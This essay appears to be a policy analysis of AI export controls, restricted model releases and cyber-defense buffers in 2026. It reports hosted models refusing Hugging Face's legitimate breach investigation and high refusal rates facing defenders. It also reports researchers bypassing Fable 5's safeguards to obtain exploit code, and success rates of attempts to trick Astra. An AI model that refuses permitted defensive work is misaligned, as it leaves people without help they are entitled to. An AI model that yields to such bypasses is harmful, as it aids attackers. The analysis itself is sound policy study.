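According to ChinaTalk, the draft would require a licence to export the weights, source code and other core technology of a large model that crosses any of three thresholds.

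| Threshold | Chinese models over it in October 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ operations in training | None, by Epoch AI's estimates | More efficient training can produce the same ability with fewer operations |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Four, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max | Developers can choose to build smaller models |
| Among the global top ten in public evaluations | Depends on the ranking | Rankings disagree, and the criteria include usage and training efficiency |

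The top-ten threshold moves with the frontier, so a model that drops out of the top ten may no longer need a licence on that ground, although it is as capable as before. The other two thresholds are fixed, but they measure what goes into a model, which is only an indirect measure of what it can do. In November, for example, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and claimed that it matches models with 2 to 3 trillion. If that is correct, a developer can stay well below the size threshold with a model as good as some of those above it.

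But models are also growing, so more of the leading Chinese ones may soon cross the threshold. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that Alibaba said in September it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

The draft also deals with dangerous abilities directly. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists a proposed export ban on certain AI tools that generate malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure. AI-assisted vulnerability discovery would need an export licence instead, presumably because defenders use it too.

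Even so, the draft leaves much of China's open-weight industry intact. It excludes technology that is already public, and Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes the ministry's promise of automatic licences for open-source development. Foreign customers could still use Chinese models through apps and programming interfaces, but installing a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) cites Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, who considers it unclear how automatic licensing would work in practice. He expects that the new requirements could delay or prevent partnerships with foreign cloud companies.

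Announcing a limit in advance may also speed up the releases it covers. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption for public technology gives companies a reason to publish large models before the final rules arrive.

One requirement that took effect immediately is that companies must register with the ministry before they transfer or license any of the listed technologies abroad. *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reports that on 22 October an account affiliated with Chinese state television said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed this process for open release and overseas licensing. Their models were already available abroad, so registration changed little for users, but it gives the government a record of who is sending which technology where.

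The public consultation closed on 15 November. Two days later, in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), the Chinese law firm JT&N still described the changes as a draft for comment and warned companies not to treat the proposed exemptions as law. On 20 November, Akin described the scope of both the controls and the registration duty as unsettled. No final catalogue appears to have followed by 4 December, which leaves registration as the only new duty in force.

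### What an imperfect limit can still achieve

A limit can reduce misuse even if some people get around it. Most users of large models depend on a company to host them. The weights of a model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, take up 1,000 gigabytes, so holding them would require 13 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. If cloud companies refused to host such a model, far fewer people could use it. Truth on the Market opposes export controls but regards firms that provide access to models as often the better point of control.

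A ban on hosting would work best against casual misuse. An organized gang could rent general-purpose servers and install the model itself, use a host in a country without the ban, or choose a smaller model that is good enough for its purpose. A hospital's security contractor would probably obey the ban and lose access to the model. Whether the public gains depends on how many attackers lack the skill or money to get around the ban, and nobody seems to have measured that.

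Limits on training are more promising as long as new capabilities appear first in very large training runs. Reuters' source estimated that Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, could slip to around the middle of 2027. Chan expects the gap between Chinese and leading US models to widen in the near term, but he also thinks that a shift to domestic chips could make the Chinese industry less vulnerable to restrictions over time. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs. If they can, the United States will have delayed Chinese developers by some months but will be less able to delay them further. The value of those months depends on what defenders do with them.

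Governments might also cooperate against a danger they all fear. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States worked with the Soviet Union and China to control nuclear, biological and chemical weapons because it served each country's own safety. China's commerce ministry has justified its draft revision of technology export restrictions partly by the risk that terrorists or other non-state actors could obtain AI for cyberattacks. Its spokesperson also called for international dialogue on AI proliferation and loss of control over AI (Xie and Huang 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*).

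Both governments also have other motives. ChinaTalk sees the proposed controls on frontier models mainly as a way to protect Chinese intellectual property, and notes that Beijing has used the catalogue in recent years to gain leverage over other countries. The US rule restricts the companies whose cooperation an agreement would need. Still, while competing over everything else, the two governments could pursue a narrow agreement to bar anyone from publishing models with certain dangerous abilities.

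Such an agreement might cover most of the developers able to spend $100 million on training. Once the cost fell to $1.2 million, the agreement would have to cover universities and small companies in dozens of countries, and at $77,000 it would have to cover individuals.

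## Do access limits concentrate power and create single points of failure?

Limits on access may be hard to enforce as AI gets cheaper, but some critics object even to limits that work. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that confining powerful AI to a few companies creates new dangers. That essay and their 2026 reply to Thompson describe four mechanisms:

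- **Shared flaws.** When many applications rely on the same model, an attacker who finds a weakness in it can exploit all of them.
- **Brittleness.** A society that relies on keeping a capability out of reach is badly exposed if the model's weights leak or a safeguard fails.
- **Market power and less outside research.** With fewer developers there is less competition, and only their own employees can study the models closely.
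- **State discretion.** Officials who decide which models a company may release gain growing control over what people may publish.

### Shared flaws and the Windows worms

Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate shared flaws with the worms that spread among Windows computers in the 2000s. A worm is a program that copies itself between machines without anyone opening a file. In August 2003 the Blaster worm exploited a flaw in the part of Windows that handles requests from other computers. Most homes and offices used Windows, so almost any network the worm reached contained more machines it could infect. A single working attack was enough to cause a worldwide outbreak, even though Microsoft had published a patch the month before.

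To see the effect of a monoculture (reliance on one product), suppose 100 hospitals use AI to manage admissions, and each AI model has a 5% chance per year of a flaw that lets attackers disable it everywhere.

| | All 100 hospitals use one model | Five unrelated models serve 20 hospitals each |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of hospitals disabled per year | 5 | 5 |
| Chance that attackers disable at least some | 5% | 23% |
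| Chance that attackers disable all 100 | 5% | About 1 in 3 million |

Using several models instead of one makes failures more frequent but much smaller. This is usually better, because if 20 of 100 hospitals are disabled, they can send patients to the other 80. But the benefit depends on the models having different weaknesses. Developers who train on similar data with similar methods may produce models with the same weaknesses.

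Hosted models can also be repaired faster than Windows. Windows users had to install the patch for Blaster themselves, whereas the developer of a hosted model can fix a flaw for all customers at once. Concentration exposes more people to each flaw, but possibly for less time.

### Brittleness and outside research

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a strategy of restricting access to AI models could fail if the weights leak, if alignment techniques (the methods that keep a model's behavior within its developer's intentions) fail, or if adversaries learn to train such models themselves. They add that restrictions draw attention away from defenses closer to the potential victims.

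The brittleness argument depends heavily on that last claim. Suppose hospitals and power companies would stop 80% of AI-assisted attacks if their government kept funding defenses, but only 30% if it relied on restrictions instead. After a leak, 70% of attacks would succeed instead of 20%. But a government can restrict access and fund defenses at the same time, as Bernardi and colleagues recommend. Brittleness is therefore a weak reason to reject limits altogether, though it is a good reason not to rely on them alone.

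Restricting a model's weights to a few companies leaves some kinds of safety research to their employees. Someone who has the weights can examine the model's internal calculations, retrain it and repeat an experiment years later. A customer of a hosted model sees only its answers, and only for as long as the developer allows it.

Outsiders can still find failures by testing hosted models. Before launching Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic worked with the US government, AISI and private organizations to attack the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon later found a way around the safeguards. But the developer decides who gets early access and how much they can see.

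### Three marks of an extraordinary intervention

The argument about state discretion comes mainly from Kapoor and Narayanan's exchange with Thompson. In his essay of 6 May 2026, Thompson praised *AI as Normal Technology*, then asked what would follow if it were wrong. He wrote that cars changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses."

Kapoor and Narayanan's reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives three marks of the kind of "extraordinary" intervention that he was willing to consider:

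1. It is precautionary, meaning that it restricts an activity because of harm that officials expect, not harm that anyone has demonstrated.
2. It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the companies that make a tool a criminal might misuse.
3. It bypasses the normal process of government through unilateral action such as an emergency declaration or executive order.

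They treat these marks as matters of degree. An intervention can be extraordinary without having all three, and the more it has, the stronger its justification should be. They consider voluntary testing before release relatively mild and chip export controls "modest."

A measure with these marks needs a strong justification, but it may have one. A law requiring companies to screen DNA orders would be precautionary and would burden suppliers who have not attacked anyone. Kapoor and Narayanan still favor better screening, presumably because it costs little and leaves most customers free to buy what they want.

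Their main objection to Thompson is that restrictions would keep growing. To keep a capability from attackers, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, and then even hosted access to capable models. Each new digital technology with dangerous uses would bring similar demands. They ask supporters where the restrictions would stop, for example whether they would include mandatory approval of every release or limits on where researchers may travel.

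That is a fair question, but Thompson had not proposed any of these measures. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that he was vague about what he wanted, and that they inferred his support for extraordinary intervention from his conclusion that AI is abnormal. They also accept that precaution is sometimes justified. They disagree with him about how much evidence a government needs before it acts, and Thompson has a point that waiting for demonstrated harm is risky when even developers cannot predict what their models will be able to do.

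### The order of 12 June 2026

A month later, the US government took a step that had all three features. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defensive cybersecurity.

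Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to the Amazon researchers' report. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and gotten it to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

#### The legal instrument

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export licence for certain transactions. He forbade the company to give any foreign national, anywhere, access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

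Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that the models could reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, as Freifeld reported for Reuters. He did not explain what made the risk unacceptable. Anthropic understood the concern to be the bypass, and said it had received only verbal evidence of it.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal powers behind the letter. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other covers exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. But the department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had held that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power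 over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power.

#### Why everyone lost access

Export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export even if that person is in the United States. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* explains that under this "deemed exports" doctrine, access to a model becomes similar to receiving controlled technical knowledge. A Canadian student in Texas and Anthropic's foreign employees would therefore have needed licences to use Fable 5.

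Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately. Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer who sued over the order, puts the time to comply at roughly 90 minutes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept its other models running.

Anthropic complied but called the order a mistake. It later reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the bypass added almost no risk. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but other researchers could check it by running the same prompts on other models.

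#### Partial release and withdrawal

The order soon met political and legal opposition. In a letter dated 18 June, members of Congress asked the Commerce Department whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process for controlling an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a company with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to cancel the order, claiming that each day without Fable 5 eroded its ability to survive (Thubron, *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*). Legion dropped the case after access returned, so the lawsuit did not settle whether the order was legal.

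On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to organizations on an approved list, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic described them as US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable, so the model with fewer safeguards returned first. This order makes sense if the government trusted the vetting of a few customers more than safeguards meant for the general public.

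Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming.

The withdrawal was conditional. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to inform it of malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

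#### How customers and rivals responded

OpenAI also faced restrictions, saying on 26 June that it had limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. The software executive Oren Michels said in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, that a product that depends on one frontier model is much less reliable if that model can suddenly disappear. Kahn (2026) found in *Anthropic's Fable model is back* that many more US companies were discussing open models, although the most capable ones were Chinese and carried their own political risks.

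Rivals used the order in their marketing. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, describe three launches as responses to it:

- The Chinese developer Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the next day and promoted its borderless access.
- Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen.
- The Japanese company Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls."

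A developer cannot train a large model in a day, so the order probably influenced the timing and advertising of GLM-5.2 more than its creation. Changes in usage are also hard to attribute to the order. Dawn reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter, a platform that gives access to many models, fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. But most of that period came before the order, and the rising cost of closed models was already pushing customers toward open ones.

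### What the order illustrates

State discretion is the mechanism the June order best illustrates. Officials acted through a private letter, agreed on terms with one company and kept the power to reverse their decision. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the lack of a public explanation led some people to suspect the government was targeting Anthropic. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk earlier that year, after Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. That motive is unproven, but it is hard to rule out when the government hasn't publicly explained the order.

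The order also shows that a hosted model can be a single point of failure, since one decision in Washington took Fable 5 away from users worldwide. Unlike the shared flaws in the Windows example, this failure didn't involve an attacker exploiting Fable 5 across its many customers. The damage was also limited for customers who could switch to another model, including Anthropic's older ones.

The case is mixed evidence of brittleness. One safeguard failed, but Anthropic had others, such as monitoring for misuse, and reported no harm from the bypass. No weights leaked. The government's reaction to a weakness caused the outage, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor mainly fear that attackers will exploit one.

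The case offers little evidence about market power. The order hurt a leading company and led some of its customers to switch to competitors. It also threatened research inside Anthropic. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that up to 70% of technical staff at leading US AI companies were born abroad, though that figure overstates how many people the order affected because some of them have become US citizens.

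### When hosted models refused a defender

A month after the order, a different kind of restriction hindered a defender. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets. Its security team needed to work out what the attackers had done from a log of more than 17,000 events, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

The team first sent the material, which included real attack commands and malicious code, to leading hosted models. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which Hugging Face said had refused a large part of the work.

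Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. AI agents using the model reconstructed the timeline, listed the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoys. The company says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

Some reports exaggerated what GLM-5.2 did. TechRadar's *Chinese open source GLM 5.2 AI model contained 'rogue' OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* credits it with containing the attack, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reports that Hugging Face used it to detect the breach. Hugging Face itself says only that GLM-5.2 analyzed the logs after a separate AI-assisted system had raised the alarm.

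The refusals happened because Anthropic designed Fable 5's safeguards to block ambiguous cybersecurity requests, including some from defenders, in order to catch more of the dangerous ones. That can be a reasonable choice for a public model, but if every available model has the same restrictions, defenders are left without help when they need it most.

Hugging Face wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own servers before an attack. Its business depends on open models, but the advice is sound regardless. A developer could also solve part of the problem by vetting security teams in advance and giving them a less restricted hosted model, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5. This would help only teams vetted before the attack, and they would still have to send stolen credentials to an outside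 company.

### Do open models avoid these problems?

Open models can become a monoculture too. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models accounted for roughly 61% of usage among the top models on OpenRouter in 2026. Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think are both built on Qwen. Every model built on Qwen may inherit its hidden flaws, even if the models have different names and owners.

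An open model would also be harder to repair than a hosted one. Alibaba could publish a corrected version of Qwen, but each organization would have to install it and perhaps repeat its own training. Some never would, like the Windows users who had not installed the patch for Blaster. But nobody could switch off all the copies at once. A country worried about losing access therefore has good reason to prefer an open model, while one worried about hidden flaws would do better to use several unrelated models, open or hosted.

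Access restrictions don't explain most of the concentration in the AI industry. Training costs keep most companies from building frontier models, and three US companies already had 55% of OpenRouter's traffic in January, months before the June order. A licensing rule could increase concentration by adding legal costs that large companies can afford more easily than small ones. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare market entry and prices before and after such a rule, or between countries with and without one. The June order was too brief and too narrow for such a comparison.

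### A few watched actors or many unwatched ones

Supporters of central control reply that a government can watch a handful of developers but not thousands. Suppose each organization with a certain model has a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe with it, through malice or carelessness. With 5 such organizations, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 5% a year. With 100, it is 63%. Closely supervising the 5 might reduce their 5% risk further.

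This result differs from the hospital example because the two calculations concern different kinds of failure. The hospitals are in serious trouble only if all their systems fail together, and using more models makes that less likely. A deliberately released pandemic needs only one reckless or malicious actor, so each additional organization with the necessary capability adds risk. The case for spreading access is therefore stronger for outages and ordinary software flaws, and the case for restricting it is stronger for harm that a single actor can inflict on everyone.

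The case for central control also assumes that access limits keep the number of actors small. For many capabilities, they would do this only while open-weight models lag behind. Isaac Harris, director of the nonprofit Frontier Security Institute, told Reuters it was still unclear how the US government would handle equally dangerous Chinese models with fewer safeguards. While the June order was in effect, Americans could not use Fable 5 but could still download GLM-5.2.

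Whoever monitors AI developers also needs oversight, because a government that can withhold permission from a few companies can use that power for purposes unrelated to safety. For example, a company that needs a licence for its next model may find it harder to refuse a government demand for help with surveillance. Such pressure on any one company would achieve less if there were many independent developers.

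A better legal process could reduce this danger while keeping restrictions. Anthropic itself says that governments should be able to block unsafe releases under a law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." Such a law could require officials to publish their reasons, set a standard of evidence, and give companies a quick appeal and enough time to comply. It would remove the third mark of an extraordinary intervention and leave officials less room to act arbitrarily. But even a fair process could end with a model going offline, so hospitals and other critical users would still need a tested replacement.

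## How much is a delay worth if restrictions leak?

A restriction that will eventually fail can still be useful if defenders get ready first. Toner's adaptation buffer rests on this idea. Tests of the newest models show officials roughly what criminals will be able to do once similar models spread, which leaves a limited time to prepare:

adaptation buffer = date of wide availability − date of clear warning

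Defenders can therefore gain time if the warning comes earlier or the capability spreads later. Suppose a developer discovers in January that its new model could help a novice attack a power grid, and anyone can download a similar model in June. The buffer is five months. If better forecasting had produced the warning the previous October, and developers of open-weight models had waited until September to publish, the buffer would have been eleven months.

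Toner favors work on forecasting specific dangerous capabilities to get earlier warnings, including trials of how much models help people make bioweapons. She also supports "limited, targeted" nonproliferation to delay the spread of these capabilities, for example by keeping the most advanced models private for some months or years before anyone publishes an equivalent.

An earlier warning restricts nobody, and defenders keep the extra months it gives them at the start of the buffer even if someone steals the model's weights and the buffer ends sooner. But the warning helps only if defenders act on it. In 2025 Toner judged that the evidence on models that help novices create known pathogens was already clear enough to start the buffer for that danger. She suggested using it to stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring and develop broad-spectrum antivirals.

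### A simple model of delay

The value of a buffer depends on how quickly defenders work. In the following illustrative model, every system starts out unprotected, and the share still unprotected halves every h months. After a buffer of t months,

share still exposed = (1/2)^(t/h)

| Time for the exposed share to halve | Exposed after 5 months | Exposed after 11 months | Gain from the longer buffer |
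|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3% | Less than 1% | 3 points |
| 4 months | 42% | 15% | 27 points |
| 24 months | 87% | 73% | 14 points |
| Never | 100% | 100% | None |

Six extra months are worth nothing if nobody uses them, and little if defense is very slow or if defenders can finish almost everything in the first five months. The gain is largest, at 28 percentage points, when the exposed share halves about every five months.

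A leak reduces this gain but doesn't necessarily eliminate it. Suppose defenders halve the exposed share every four months and a government plans an eleven-month buffer, but there is a 50% chance that the model leaks after five months. The average share exposed is then about 28%, compared with 42% if the government had planned for only five months, so the restriction still delivers half of its intended benefit.

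Because exposure depends only on the ratio t/h, doubling the speed of defense reduces it as much as doubling the buffer. With a halving time of 24 months and a five-month buffer, either change would cut the share exposed when the buffer ends from 87% to 75%. Faster defense also keeps helping after the buffer ends.

This model works best for attacks whose damage grows with the number of exposed systems, such as computer worms. It understates the damage from attackers who can choose their targets. If a country has 1,000 hospitals and 15% remain exposed, a ransomware gang still has 150 to choose from, probably more than it could attack in a year. Assuming a constant halving time is also optimistic, since the last systems to be protected often belong to the owners with the least money.

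### Project Glasswing

The clearest recent attempt to create a buffer began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public because it considered the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic instead gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026).

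Anthropic reported in its May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical in severity. Anthropic did not report how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed, but individual companies showed signs of progress. Mozilla fixed the 271 Firefox bugs mentioned earlier, and a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual.

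More detailed figures exist for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. The table compares the May totals, some of which Krikorian cited, with those on a dashboard from Anthropic (2026).

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
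| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers fixed more than 500 flaws in a little over five months, and the share they had fixed doubled. But the backlog of reported flaws almost tripled. The comparison is imperfect because the May count of candidates covers only Mythos Preview, while the November count covers all Claude models. Anthropic has also sent many reports without independent checks, so some may be false alarms. The count of fixes may miss patches that maintainers released quietly, but it includes a patch as soon as the maintainer releases it, even if few users have installed it.

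Too few people were available to check reports and write fixes. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the candidates and confirmed 94% as real. In May Anthropic reported that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, yet some maintainers had asked the company to slow its reports because they could not keep up. Companies repairing their own code moved faster. In three weeks, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

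Anthropic's spending did not match this shortage well. At launch, the company committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model but only $4 million in donations to open-source security organizations. In August it added $35 million for open-source security, again as credits. Credits can pay for AI that drafts patches, but a volunteer still has to decide whether to trust the patches.

Outsiders could check only part of this record. In June the security company VulnCheck found 27 fixed flaws on Anthropic's public ledger, although Anthropic had claimed 88 security advisories. Anthropic withholds details until a disclosure period ends, which may explain the difference (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). By November it had listed many more identifiers that anyone could look up.

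#### How long the head start lasted

The length of the head start depends on what counts as a comparable model. By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already publicly available, had almost matched Mythos Preview's first result on AISI's simulated company network. Anthropic released Fable 5, with safeguards against hacking, to the public nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview.

For defenders, the more important date is when attackers get a similar model without effective safeguards. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic expected many competitors to have such models within 6 to 12 months and warned that they could release them without protections against misuse. That forecast, December 2026 to June 2027, implies a head start of 8 to 14 months from the April announcement, roughly in line with AISI's 2025 estimate of how far open-weight models lag on cyber tasks.

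Krikorian thought the head start might already be ending in June, when Chinese developers published the weights of Kimi K2.7-Code and GLM-5.2. He conceded that this did not prove the models matched Mythos.

Glasswing partners clearly used the time, but the figures do not measure how many attacks they prevented. Publicly available models could also have found many of the same flaws. Once attackers have a comparable open-weight model, researchers could run it on both the April 2026 and current versions of the partners' software. The serious flaws it finds only in the older versions would indicate how much the partners gained from their head start. Running the same test on similar software from companies outside Glasswing would help separate that gain from ordinary maintenance.

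### The staged release of GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic withheld a whole model, whereas OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and tried to withhold its most dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*), and confirmed on 1 September that it did (*Path to Astra*). By OpenAI's definition, this means the model can find unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

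OpenAI gave Astra's full abilities to a small group of testers before opening them to more defenders. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the group included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted-access program, but that OpenAI declined to name the organizations. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Constellation Research, 2026) reported that OpenAI launched the model on 3 September to customers of Daybreak, its program for cyber defenders, ahead of broader availability.

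In August, OpenAI introduced two tiers of Daybreak in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Blue gives approved defenders general models with fewer safeguards, for tasks such as reviewing code and responding to incidents. Red offers models trained for cybersecurity to people who need to write exploits or test systems by attacking them. In OpenAI's internal test, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of advanced requests with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% with Red access.

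The restriction on ordinary users depends on safeguards that can fail, so an ability inside a public model can leak without anyone stealing the weights. When OpenAI's testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden cyber assistance, it refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give an attacker a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The actual risk should be lower, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI also uses classifiers and account monitoring.

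Some defenders have fixed real weaknesses with Daybreak. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, found four flaws in software used by EU institutions, and that all four were later fixed. Poland's cyber response team, CERT Polska, used OpenAI models to help find six flaws in the router software MikroTik RouterOS. The manufacturer released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that they stopped attacks it had observed. That is better evidence of a benefit than a count of bugs, but it comes from OpenAI's own account, which does not specify how much of the work required Astra.

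By November OpenAI was putting more effort into repairs. It made another model, GPT-6 Cyber, available to some Red customers. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) relays two different accounts of its work on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. CyberScoop reported exploits for 948 flaws, all since patched. TechCrunch reported that OpenAI had prepared patches for 948 potential issues at a cost of $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw if every issue is real. OpenAI also introduced Defense Factory, a tool in which AI agents investigate flaws and propose fixes for engineers to review, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026).

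### Whether a few months matter

In Schneier on Security's *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier discusses the June export order and argues that a ban at best delays the problem briefly. He assumes that other leading models are at most a few months behind and open models less than a year behind. The delay might be useful if countries used it to agree on a response, but he sees no institution able to organize one.

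Schneier adds that attackers may not need a new model. Much of an AI system's ability comes from its harness, the ordinary software that gives a model tools and directs its work. He reports that a Prague company reproduced Anthropic's few verifiable results with a smaller, cheaper model and a more sophisticated harness. Building a harness doesn't require a large data center, so controls on chips and weights would do little to stop it. Toner similarly warns that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. Either development could end a buffer early, even if every restriction holds.

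His argument is stronger against relying on a ban than against seeking any delay. Mozilla did not need an international agreement to repair Firefox. But someone has to do the repairs, so Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience implies that a few months' delay is useful only alongside investment in defense. The backlog of open-source flaws supports them. Giving maintainers another six months would help, but paying more of them would also help, and would continue to do so after attackers had caught up.

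Others think that even a short delay can be decisive. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) suggest in *The Next Mythos Moments* that defenders of important software might have needed only a few weeks. Toner finds that some supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, expect AI to advance so quickly that limits would matter only briefly. They want to delay open releases by a year or two while defenders prepare, which is close to her own position.

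Rapid progress makes each month of delay more valuable if AI also does much of the defensive work. A company that can scan its code and test patches in days could do a lot with an extra month. But rapid progress can also bring the next dangerous model before defenders have finished preparing for the last one. Toner is pessimistic about society's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic disruption and the possible loss of control of AI.

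Short delays are much less useful for biological risks. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that vaccines, resilient infrastructure and stockpiles all have long lead times. In the model above, these defenses belong closer to the 24-month row, where an eleven-month buffer leaves 73% exposed. A government would do better to start preparing after an early warning than to wait until a developer announces a dangerous model and then ask for a few months' delay. Delay may still be worthwhile for a possible pandemic, because even a modest reduction in exposure could save many lives.

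### What a delay costs

Restricting access most immediately hurts defenders outside the chosen group. Anthropic added about 150 organizations to Glasswing in June, bringing the total to roughly 200, yet estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the best cyber tools. The program therefore included at most about one in a thousand of them. That fraction understates the program's reach, because many partners write software that others use. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people.

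Defenders who get access later also have a shorter buffer. On 21 August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that enterprise customers could scan their own code with Mythos 5. They had waited four and a half months longer than the launch partners. If attackers obtained a comparable model in early December, the launch partners would have had eight months to prepare and these customers about three and a half. If the exposed share halves every four months, it would be 25% for the partners and 55% for the customers.

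The August arrangement also eases the trade-off. Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot give Mythos 5 instructions directly, so they get much of its defensive value with less opportunity for misuse. This suits companies repairing their own code better than researchers investigating an unfamiliar attack. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders still faced high refusal rates across the leading models in August. TechCrunch later found that some researchers thought Blue's limits left them at a disadvantage against attackers using open-weight models without safeguards.

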